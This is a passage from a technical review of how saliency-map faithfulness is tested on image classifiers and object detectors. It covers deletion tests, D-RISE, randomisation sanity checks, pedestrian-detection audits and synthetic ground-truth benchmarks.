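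Rong and colleagues therefore filled each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels, which makes it hard to see. They found that retraining then made little difference, so they left it out. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), needs up to 99% less computation than ROAR. Its rankings of saliency methods also depended less on whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels were removed first.

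*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested more varied networks and datasets and found that ROAD was no better than simple baselines. The rankings of saliency methods diverged strongly between networks, datasets and test protocols. They were highly stable only between snapshots from a single training run.

ROAR and ROAD also give better scores to maps that highlight large, solid patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two rankings that never used the network. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered gaps leave enough of every part of the bird to recognise it, but a rectangle can remove the whole head.

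They then smoothed the maps from several attribution methods, either by blurring them or by replacing each score with the highest one nearby. Smoothing improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons and the ROAD score in 154 of 162. Yet it uses nothing but the map, so it cannot add information about the network. If $A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ the smoothed map, $X$ the image and $Z$ the network and method behind the map, then

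$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Song and colleagues also construct an extreme case with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label is the colour of pixel 1. One map marks pixel 1 or pixel 2 depending on the network, so it reveals which network produced it. A classifier retrained without the marked pixel can still reach 75% accuracy. If the map is changed to always mark pixel 1, it no longer contains any information about the network, but the retrained classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, which counts as an improvement under ROAR.

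Smoothing a saliency map discards information but can still make the map more accurate, just as the average of several noisy thermometer readings is usually closer to the truth than a single reading. Some of the gain from smoothing may therefore be a real improvement. A fair test would compare a smooth map with an equally smooth random map, so that both remove patches of similar shape.

### Breast scans and four ways to remove a patch

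Results depend just as strongly on the replacement in a medical system. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study from September 2026, used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Its classifier, a vision transformer, processes each scan as a series of slices. Transformers use "attention" weights to pass information between image patches. The study covers seven attribution methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout build their maps from these weights alone. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine the weights with gradients, while Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM use gradients and feature maps.

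The experimenters removed patches in four ways. They painted them black or white, using values outside the range of the test images, or filled them with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth way, attention masking, cuts the selected patches out of the transformer's attention calculation, so that no artificial pixels enter the network. These are the deletion areas on the 116 test scans, averaged over the three classes:

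| Map | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The table leaves out GMAR, for which the paper gives two different scores under attention masking. It also leaves out the two methods that use attention alone, which the paper tested only with attention masking.

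With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random map by only 0.008, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the same maps are tested with attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead over random grows to 0.176 and HiResCAM clearly beats random. Black patches disrupt this network so badly that its confidence collapses wherever they fall, which leaves little room for a good map to do better.

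The choice also affects which method ranks first. Gradient Attention Rollout narrowly leads with black patches, Grad-CAM leads with white or dark ones, and the two tie under attention masking. If only the first 30% of the removal counts, Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first again.

Comparing the maps is also difficult because some explain a particular class and others do not. Gradient methods can produce a map for "malignant", for instance, while maps built from attention alone are the same for every class. To compare them on equal terms, the study averaged each gradient method's maps over all three classes. Much of Grad-CAM's lead turned out to depend on explaining a specific class. After averaging, its deletion area under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was behind Attention Rollout at 0.413 and not far from the 0.512 of a random map.

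The study favors attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods better. But better separation does not prove that the ranking is right, because a transformer trained on complete scans may also react oddly to missing patches. Attention masking also can't be used on convolutional networks, which have no attention to mask. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a stronger network.

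### A rule that a map must beat the best control

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) set a pass mark before running their tests. Their classifier flags AI-generated photographs in customer reviews on a marketplace, where people can use fakes to claim refunds. They wanted to know whether a saliency map could serve as evidence if a customer appealed.

The team first found that their strongest classifier relied on a shortcut, mostly telling file formats apart. Their 169,751 real photographs were stored as WebP and their 16,776 synthetic ones as JPEG. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.09 for guessing on these data. The classifier scored 0.9999 on test images of products it had never seen, but its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the synthetic test images to WebP.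 The scores of five publicly available classifiers changed by at most 0.07 after the same conversion, so the conversion had not destroyed the traces of AI generation.

The team first converted the synthetic images to WebP and retrained. The new classifier scored 0.9976 on converted images but detected only a quarter of synthetic files in their original format, because it had learned to recognise the team's own conversion. It gave half of these files a probability of 0.0004 or less of being synthetic. The team then applied the same final conversion to both classes. This raised the score on files in their original formats from 0.680 to 0.892, averaged over three training runs, and the team selected this version.

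The team changed the suspected cue and measured performance again. They did not use saliency maps to find the shortcut or to make either repair. Compression traces cover the whole photograph, so there is no particular region for a heat map to highlight.

Under Kuturin and colleagues' rule, deleting what a saliency map highlights must lower the classifier's score more than deleting what the best control map highlights, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference must be above zero. The controls were random noise, a central blob and an edge drawing. The team deleted regions by blurring them. They compared the maps image by image, which cancels out differences in how hard the images are.

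On the first repaired classifier, no map did better than a random one. That classifier labeled 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real, whatever they contained, so its score depended little on the image and a map had almost nothing to explain. This is a problem for safety work, because engineers would want to diagnose a network that always outputs "no".

On the selected classifier, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on 200 real photographs that an AI tool had altered in one region, and 8 of 17 did so on 60 fully synthetic images. The 17 include the blob and the edge drawing, neither of which passed, so among the actual attribution methods the counts are 12 and 8 out of 15. A selection of the results, with 95% intervals, shows how much the margins varied:

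| Map | Advantage over random, edited images | Advantage over random, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.052 (0.024 to 0.085) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
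| Central blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |

Pool decomposition, one of the team's own methods, scores each patch by its contribution to a summary that the classifier computes near its output. It passes on edited images because the team used the random map as the control for the deletion test. The central blob averaged 0.037 on that test, higher than the random map and only slightly below pool decomposition's 0.045. If the team had read the rule strictly and used the blob as the best control, some of the weaker methods would probably have failed.

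Grad-CAM tied for first place on the breast scans, but here neither it nor two related methods showed an advantage on either set of images. RISE had the largest advantage on edited images, but only 5 of its 200 maps there contained any positive scores. The other 195 could still rank regions for the test, but they would appear blank in a display that shows only evidence in favour of "synthetic". The methods that did well in the deletion test also didn't always highlight the edited region. Occlusion's maps overlapped with it much less than the central blob did, perhaps because many edits were near the middle.

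Kuturin and colleagues say that passing one causal test with one kind of replacement does not make a map a faithful explanation, and that failing it does not prove the map uninformative, especially with only 60 synthetic images. Blurring may favour occlusion, which works by covering regions. When they filled the gaps with average colours instead, on the first repaired classifier, the apparent advantage of their region-based methods became a disadvantage. They did not repeat that check on the selected classifier. They also ran no study with moderators, so nobody knows whether the maps would help to settle an appeal.

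### A good deletion score read as proof

Other applied work draws firmer conclusions from less evidence. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise hand signs on a phone and wanted to confirm that it used the hand and not the background. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random ranking, and an insertion area of 0.888, compared with 0.605. They describe this as "confirming" that the network relies on the highlighted region.

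The gap is large, and the classifier may well rely on the hand. But the random control deleted pixels in random order, while deletion guided by Grad-CAM's coarse grid removes solid patches. When Song and colleagues tested bird photographs, deleting solid patches disrupted the network's predictions far more than deleting scattered pixels, even though neither ranking used the network. Ahmed and Syfullah also tried only one replacement for the deleted pixels, a blurred copy of the image, and the MRI and marketplace studies both found that a different replacement can change the result.

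They prefer Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM++, a variant with tighter maps, partly because of a measure that multiplies the image by the map and records the drop in the network's confidence. The drop was 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Grad-CAM++. Broad maps do better on this measure, since a map with the highest score everywhere would leave the image intact and cause no drop. Running the same test on a central blob or an outline of the hand, drawn without the network, would have shown how much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from the network.

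## Tests on object detectors

Researchers have tested saliency maps on object detectors much less often than on classifiers, and the tests are harder to design.

### Many boxes instead of one score

A classifier returns a score for every class, so an attribution method always has a number to explain. A detector starts with many candidate boxes, called proposals. It discards those with low confidence, then uses non-maximum suppression to remove those that mostly duplicate a higher-scoring box. Each remaining box has a label, a score and four coordinates, and a user might want an explanation of any of these.

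Altering the image also causes more trouble with a detector than with a classifier. If an experimenter covers part of a street scene, the detector returns a new set of boxes, which may not include a match for the one under study. *DExT* (2022), which presents a toolkit for explaining detectors, warns that removing pixels can make boxes appear or disappear elsewhere in the image. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for choosing which new box to compare with the old one.

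Saliency methods built for classifiers can fail when researchers apply them directly to object detectors. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on the detector YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021). The map for one person also highlighted other people, because a single feature map near YOLOv3's output contains many detections.

A saliency map can add to a detector's bounding box, which shows where the object is but not which evidence the detector used. Petsiuk and colleagues found a detector that relied on ski poles to find skis, and a case in which the Apple logo mattered most for the label "laptop".

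### How D-RISE works

Their method, D-RISE, adapts the random masking of RISE. The user chooses a target detection $d_t$, which consists of a box $L_t$ and a list of class probabilities $P_t$. The program then covers random parts of the image, usually with 5,000 masks drawn from a 16 by 16 grid, and runs the detector on each masked copy.

Next, it compares the target with every proposal $d_j$ from the masked copy. The similarity is a product of three numbers:

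$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot \frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The second is close to 1 when the two lists of class probabilities are alike. The third, $O_j$, is the detector's confidence that the proposal contains any object, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't compute it. D-RISE multiplies the three numbers, so a proposal must score high on all of them to count as a match.

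For example, suppose that one proposal has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object confidence of 0.5. Its similarity is 0.36. A second proposal has the right class and a confidence of 0.9, but an IoU of only 0.3, which gives 0.27. D-RISE keeps the higher value, 0.36, as the weight $w_i$ of this mask. The saliency map is the weighted sum of all the masks:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

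D-RISE gives a pixel a high score if the detector tends to find the target when that pixel is visible. It uses the same set of masked copies for every detection in the image. On a data-centre graphics card, D-RISE with 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, an older and slower detector.

### The first evaluation of D-RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes around objects in 80 categories. They used deletion and insertion tests with the similarity $s$ in place of a class score. They also used the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest point falls on the object. These are the results for YOLOv3:

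| Method | Highest point inside the labelled box | Highest point on the object's outline or within it | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE scored best in every comparison, but its lead over the plain gradient in the deletion test was only 0.002. Its much larger lead in the pointing game is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can score well there without any information about the evidence the detector used. The comparison did not include a control map that marks only the centre of the detected box. Such a map would get a perfect score on all detections whose IoU with the labelled box is above 0.5. The centre must lie inside the labelled box in these cases, because otherwise the labelled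 box could cover at most half of the detected one.

The team also scrambled the detector's weights, and the maps became unintelligible, as they should. In another experiment, they planted a fault by putting a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box and training a new YOLOv3 on the altered images. When they later moved the dot onto empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. The average map for all hydrants also had a bright spot at the top left corner. D-RISE can therefore reveal this kind of shortcut, but the team knew where to look, and they describe their analysis as retrospective.

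The maps also revealed an unsuspected cue that had not been planted. The average map for sinks was bright above the bounding box, which led the team to realise that the labels left out the tap. The detector had learned to use the tap even though it was outside the box. Relying on the tap to detect sinks is harmless, but maps could reveal dangerous cues in the same way.

Finally, 32 online workers compared D-RISE maps from YOLOv3 and a smaller, less accurate version for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. They preferred the maps from the more accurate detector 50.2% of the time and those from the other 27.4%. Like the earlier Grad-CAM experiment, this experiment could not test whether the maps help anyone notice an error.

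### Scrambling the weights of three detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the randomisation tests on Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. They applied four saliency methods to each detector: Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. For every detection, they made one map for the label and one for each box coordinate.

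The researchers scrambled the detector's weights in stages and judged the resulting saliency maps by eye on six criteria. For example, a method lost a point if its map for the scrambled detector looked like an edge drawing or contained a regular grid pattern, and gained a point if the map's texture had changed. The highest possible score was 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | With SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | With SmoothGrad |
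|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. On EfficientDet-D0 and SSD512, all four methods got the same score, while Guided Backpropagation's score ranged from 1 to 7 across detectors. A developer therefore can't assume a method will pass on one detector because it passed on another.

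Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three detectors, but part of its advantage comes simply from having no ReLU steps. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at those steps, so on EfficientDet-D0 the two methods are identical. In 2018, Guided Backpropagation failed and the plain gradient passed. EfficientDet-D0's maps were also noisy after the detector was scrambled, which tends to improve scores on this test. Faster R-CNN was at a disadvantage because its maps contained a checkerboard pattern that remained after scrambling, which kept the similarity index high even as the pattern shifted across the image.

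The evidence is also limited. The scores summarise what the team saw in 15 randomly chosen detections, and the paper is inconsistent about what counts as passing. In one place it reports that all the methods passed the weight test, and in another that only EfficientDet-D0 produced maps that passed both tests.

For the label test, the team used sonar images of rubbish on the seabed, because training a detector on COCO takes much longer. They trained one SSD on the true labels and another on random labels with noise added to the box positions. The maps from the two detectors differed for every method. For some objects, however, only the texture and the strength of the scores changed, so the team recommended running the test separately for each class.

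*DExT* applied deletion and insertion tests to the same three detectors and four methods, and ranked them differently. In its tests, SSD had the most faithful explanations, and Integrated Gradients came last on all three detectors. Both sets of results can be true, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still rank pixels badly. But together they don't give a developer a clear reason to prefer either detector.

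*DExT* measured seven effects of each deletion, including changes in the class probability and the IoU, and how far the box moved. No method explained both the label and the position substantially better than the others on all three detectors. A team that cares about both whether a pedestrian is present and where may therefore need two methods, each validated separately.

### Why weak detections seem to have better maps

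Comparing deletion areas between detectors, or between groups of detections, is risky for another reason. The area depends on how strong the detection was before anyone deleted a pixel. Suppose that two maps rank the pixels of their images equally well, and that each detector response falls in a straight line to zero as the pixels disappear. One response starts at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. The areas are

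$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.3 = 0.15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.8 = 0.40$$

Because a low area counts as good, the map for the weak detection appears far more faithful, even though the whole difference comes from the starting values.

Dividing each area by its starting value gives 0.5 in both cases and removes the problem here, but the correction becomes unreliable when the starting value is close to zero. If a response starts at 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the area changes the corrected result by 0.5.

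This confound matters for safety because weak detections are the most likely to become misses. An engineer who tested whether the maps can be trusted for barely visible pedestrians would be falsely reassured.

### Pedestrians in two driving datasets

In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) measured how strong the confound is in practice and tested whether maps remain equally faithful under domain shift, when the data a system processes in use differ from the data it was tested on. The audit used one fixed detector, YOLOv8s, and two datasets of video from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. It included 300 detected pedestrians from each dataset, 100 from each third of the detector's confidence range.

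The audit cropped each image to a region about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box. It compared D-RISE, with 2,000 masks and five repetitions, with EigenCAM, which summarises a layer's activations by their main pattern of variation and needs only one run of the network. EigenCAM's map doesn't depend on which detection the user wants to explain. The deletion test blacked out pixels in 25 steps and recorded the detector's confidence multiplied by the IoU with the original box. The largest share of the crop removed is 0.5 in the paper's text but 0.3 in its table of settings. The comparison between the two datasets is still valid because both went through the same procedure, but the absolute areas can't be reliably compared with other studies until the code has been checked.

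The weak detections appeared to have the better maps. The mean deletion area for D-RISE rose from 0.083 in the lowest third of confidence to 0.200 in the highest in PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 in JAAD. The area also correlated with the strength of the detection in the intact crop, with a rank correlation of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the detections identically. EigenCAM showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.74 over both datasets, which suggests that the deletion test, not D-RISE, causes the pattern.

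Florez-Zela then sorted the detections into five bins by strength and compared the two datasets within each bin. A positive gap means the maps for PIE were less faithful. The intervals are at the 95% level.

| Strength of detection | Gap for D-RISE | Gap for EigenCAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 (−0.004 to 0.015) | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.044) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 (0.013 to 0.055) | −0.003 (−0.047 to 0.040) |
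| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 (0.023 to 0.063) | 0.040 (−0.012 to 0.092) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 (0.030 to 0.066) | 0.061 (0.002 to 0.120) |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.011 (−0.013 to 0.034) | −0.008 (−0.119 to 0.104) |

For D-RISE, a clear gap remained in the three central bins. Within each of these bins, a random PIE detection has a larger area than a random detection from the other dataset about 70% of the time. The two groups' average strengths differed by at most 0.013 in these bins, so the confound cannot explain much of the gap. None of EigenCAM's gaps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its intervals are much wider than D-RISE's, so this is weak evidence that its maps are equally faithful on both datasets.

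The cause of the gap is unknown. Pedestrians in the two datasets may differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden, and the groups were too small to separate these factors. Florez-Zela advises teams to validate maps separately for each set of operating conditions and warns against reading the gaps as safety margins. The advice is sound even without a known cause, because a team that validated D-RISE only on JAAD would have overestimated how faithful its maps were on PIE.

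The audit also found a large difference between the methods, with a mean area of 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM. This is weaker evidence for D-RISE than it looks, because D-RISE builds its maps by blacking out parts of the crop and recording the same response that the deletion test uses, so the test favors it. The audit also had no control map. A central blob would have been hard to beat, because the pedestrian fills roughly the middle ninth of each crop, and deleting that 11% of the pixels removes the whole person.

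### The pedestrians who drop out of the audit

The most dangerous error a car's detector can make is to miss a pedestrian, and the audit contains no such cases. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 labelled pedestrians per dataset. YOLOv8s produced a matching box for 4,386 of them in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD, even with a confidence threshold of 0.001. The audit excluded the other 27% and 21% before any maps were made. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of faithfulness, because a deletion test needs a response that can fall.

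Other evaluations have the same gap. *EIVE* (2026), which explains transformer-based detectors, computes its scores only on valid detections. A method could therefore score very well on all of these tests and still be useless for the failures that matter most.

D-RISE can in principle explain a missed object, because the user can supply the target instead of the detector, by drawing a box around the object and giving the correct label. In one photograph, a detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map for the backpack highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector recognises the relevant features but loses the object in a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. A map that highlights nothing relevant would suggest that the detector never learned the features.

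The team did not test these hypotheses. The map shows which parts of the image help the detector produce something like the missing box, not why it produced no such box in the intact image. An engineer who suspects non-maximum suppression can check directly by listing the proposals from before that step.

Some methods identify the parts of an image that hinder a correct detection. *BSED* (2023) can do this because it uses Shapley values, which can be negative. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know when a detector misses an object.

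### Searching for a view that brings the object back

A newer family of methods searches for parts of the image that, shown alone, let the detector find the object. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) splits the image into a set $V$ of about 100 small regions. Let $m(X)$ be the best match to the target, measured as IoU times confidence, when only the regions in $X$ are visible. The method scores a set of regions $S$ by

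$$F(S) = m(S) + 1 - m(V\setminus S)$$

The score is high when the detector can find the object from the regions in $S$ but not from the rest of the image. The search starts with an empty set, adds whichever region raises $F$ most, and repeats until it has ranked every region. For 100 regions, it must test $100 + 99 + \dots + 1 = 5{,}050$ sets. Each set takes two runs of the detector, so each object takes 10,100 runs.

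This kind of search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score if each region adds less the more regions are already in the set. A detector that needs three regions together to recognise an object breaks this condition, because the first region raises $F$ by 1, the second by nothing and the third by 1 again. The guarantee is therefore unproven for real detectors.

*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the search faster. PhaseWin tests all the remaining regions once and adds the best one. It then discards regions whose gain was small compared with the best, searches closely among the most promising ones, and starts a new round when the gains drop off.

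Both methods were designed for detectors that link images with text, such as Grounding DINO, which detects objects that the user names. For failures, the researchers measured the share of objects that the detector got wrong at first but detected correctly when given only a limited part of the image, chosen using the map. A correct detection needed an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above the detector's usual threshold. The table gives this share for COCO and for rare categories in LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 kinds of object.

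| Method | Wrong label, COCO | Undetected, COCO | Undetected, rare LVIS categories | Detector runs per undetected COCO object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38% | 16% | 5% | not reported |
| D-RISE | 50% | 27% | 19% | 5,000 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 regions | 70% | 41% | 30% | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 51% | 34% | 17% | 428 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 64% | 44% | 25% | 2,160 |

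With 100 regions, PhaseWin found views that recovered 44% of the undetected COCO objects, slightly more than the full search, with about a fifth of the computation. Gu and colleagues claim that PhaseWin achieves over 95% of the full search's faithfulness with 20% of its computation, but this doesn't hold for rare categories, where PhaseWin recovered 25% of the undetected objects and the full search recovered 30%.

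A recovered object is causal evidence, because the detector misses it in the whole image and finds it when part of the image is hidden. If hiding a bench makes the detector find the person beside it, an engineer can paste the bench into other photographs to see whether the detector misses people there too. Without that second test, the recovery may be a coincidence. The search tries thousands of views and uses the correct answer to choose among them, so it may find one that works for reasons specific to that photograph. The comparison includes no random ranking of the regions, which would show how often objects are recovered by chance. Grad-CAM's 16% gives a rough idea of that rate, because its maps also did badly on this detector in other tests.

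More than half of the undetected COCO objects were not recovered by any of the methods. The undetected objects also include ones that the detector found with too little confidence or boxed badly, which are presumably easier to recover than a pedestrian who does not appear in the output at all.

All these methods also need somebody to supply the correct box and label, so they can help engineers study known failures but can't warn a car about a pedestrian it has just missed. Run-time monitors address that problem. *LFA* (2026), for example, trains a monitor to flag frames in which the detector missed something.

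Engineers can also diagnose misses without a saliency map. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identify five ways a detector can miss an object, each tied to the failure of a specific component, and count how often each occurs. In tests on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, they found that the mix of causes differed significantly between standard benchmarks and images from robots. A team can use these counts to decide which component to repair, whereas a heat map gives only indirect evidence of this. The counts don't show what in the scene triggered a failure, but a search-based map might help with that.

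## Experiments with a known right answer

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on in an ordinary photograph, so experimenters who use deletion tests have to infer them from changes in the network's score. They can avoid some of this guesswork by drawing the images themselves or by deliberately putting a fault into the network, because they then know what a faithful map should mark before they compute one.

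### Images with one relevant region

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used networks that answer questions about computer-generated scenes. If the question is "What colour is the small cube?", the answer depends only on the cube, so a good map should mark it. They compared ten attribution methods, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons.

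In another design, researchers paste an object from one photograph onto a scene from another and give the picture two labels, such as "dog" and "kitchen". A network that names objects and one that names scenes should then get different maps for the same picture. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of networks and pairs of images for which the relative importance of features was known in advance. Some methods were more prone to false positives, giving too much credit to less important features.

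A benchmark from May 2026 uses even simpler pictures. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed one of six shapes (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the colour, size, angle and position of the shapes at random and drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool, so the background doesn't predict the label. The right answer $G$ is a mask with 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere. A map $L$ gets the score

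$$\mathrm{sim}(L, G) = \frac{L\cdot G}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

which is 1 for a map that marks the shape evenly and nothing else. A map that evenly marks an area four times as large, including the shape, gets 0.5. If the shape covers 1% of the picture, an evenly bright map of the whole picture gets 0.1.

Domeniconi and colleagues used these scores to rank measures for evaluating maps, not the attribution methods. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and checked which measures agreed with the known answers. Average Drop agreed least. It is a popular measure, similar to the one that favoured broad maps in the sign-language study. On ordinary photographs, a map with the same middling value at all but two pixels did about as well on Average Drop as maps from real attribution methods.

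ARCC, a measure that Domeniconi and colleagues propose, agreed best with the known right answer. It combines ROAD, the deletion test that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels, with rewards for small highlighted areas and for maps that stay the same when the rest of the image is dimmed. Some of its lead over ROAD may come from the reward for small areas, since the pictures were designed to include very small shapes. On a second benchmark, with drawings of birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well and Average Drop again came last.

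### Birds with removable parts

The second benchmark was *FunnyBirds* (2023), which contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software draws the birds, experimenters can draw the same bird without its beak and with the background showing where the beak was. The importance of part $j$ is the change in the network's output when that part is missing:

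$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Deletion tests on photographs have one main weakness, which is that removing part of an image produces a kind of image the network wasn't trained on. This benchmark avoids the problem by including birds with missing parts in the training images. Its overall score averages three results: whether the map covers the parts the network needs, whether the map's scores for the parts match the measured effects of removing them, and whether the map marks different parts when the user asks about a different species.

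Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the idea in September 2026 to black-and-white silhouettes, tables of numbers and time series. Some species differed only in colour, so they kept 47 of the 50 for the silhouettes. One of their scores adds up the overlap between the map and the measured importance, after scaling both to a total of 1:

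$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

Suppose the wings truly account for 0.6 of the importance and the beak for 0.4. A map that gives 0.5 to the wings, 0.2 to the beak and 0.3 to the background scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods across the three kinds of data, including RISE, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient on the silhouettes. They reported significant limitations in current methods.

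Their ResNet-50 made mistakes on the silhouettes, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.89. They argue that this does no harm, because the right answer comes from the network's own responses. If the network ignores beaks, removing the beak doesn't change its output, so the beak's correct importance is zero. A hand-drawn mask could still mark the beak as important.

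However, removing one part at a time measures only one kind of importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, the "right" answer is zero for both, as it was for the lesion and the hospital tag in the earlier example. If Integrated Gradients split the credit between them, the benchmark would count that as an error. The benchmark also favours methods that themselves work by covering regions.

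### Did the network use the intended cue?

An experimenter who draws a mask as the right answer must still show that the network used what is under it. Domeniconi and colleagues rely on the facts that the backgrounds cannot predict the label and that all four networks classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly. This shows that the networks used the shapes, but not which pixels of the shapes they used. A network could recognise a triangle from one corner. A faithful map would then mark only that corner, and if the corner made up a tenth of the triangle, the map would score just 0.32.

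Domeniconi and colleagues also count any highlighted background as an error. But a network can detect an outline only by comparing the pixels on either side of it, so changing the background next to a shape may well change the output. These background pixels, like the empty corner of the X-ray in the suppressor example, can affect the output without predicting the label.

An experimenter can make the right answer more certain by making every cue but one useless. For example, they could shuffle the labels of photographs in two classes and then add a small mark to every image with the first label. Only the mark now predicts the label, so a network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also altered existing datasets to create a known answer. They found several deficiencies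 in saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, and recommended testing new methods this way before deploying them.

Artificial data may be too simple to predict how well a method works on real images. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic benchmark, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive but presents them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before use. That is a good reason to take failures seriously, but a pass is less informative, since a method that finds a circle among cartoon figures may still miss a faint mark on an X-ray. These benchmarks also don't test whether a person looking at a map would realise that the network is faulty.

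### Birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo

Experiments with planted faults come closer to testing whether saliency maps make networks safer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) classified faults by whether they come from the training data, the network's weights, or the images the network receives in use. They planted four faults across these three classes, computed maps with up to 15 attribution methods, and asked 54 people to judge networks with the help of maps.

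To create a shortcut, researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network on these images. They confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut by showing it skies and bamboo forests without animals. It gave the label that went with the background 97% of the time.

A good map of this network should mark the background and leave the animal blank. For similarity to this ideal map, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on SSIM, the structural similarity index, while random noise scored almost zero. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08, although they had been the only clear successes in the ROAR deletion test.

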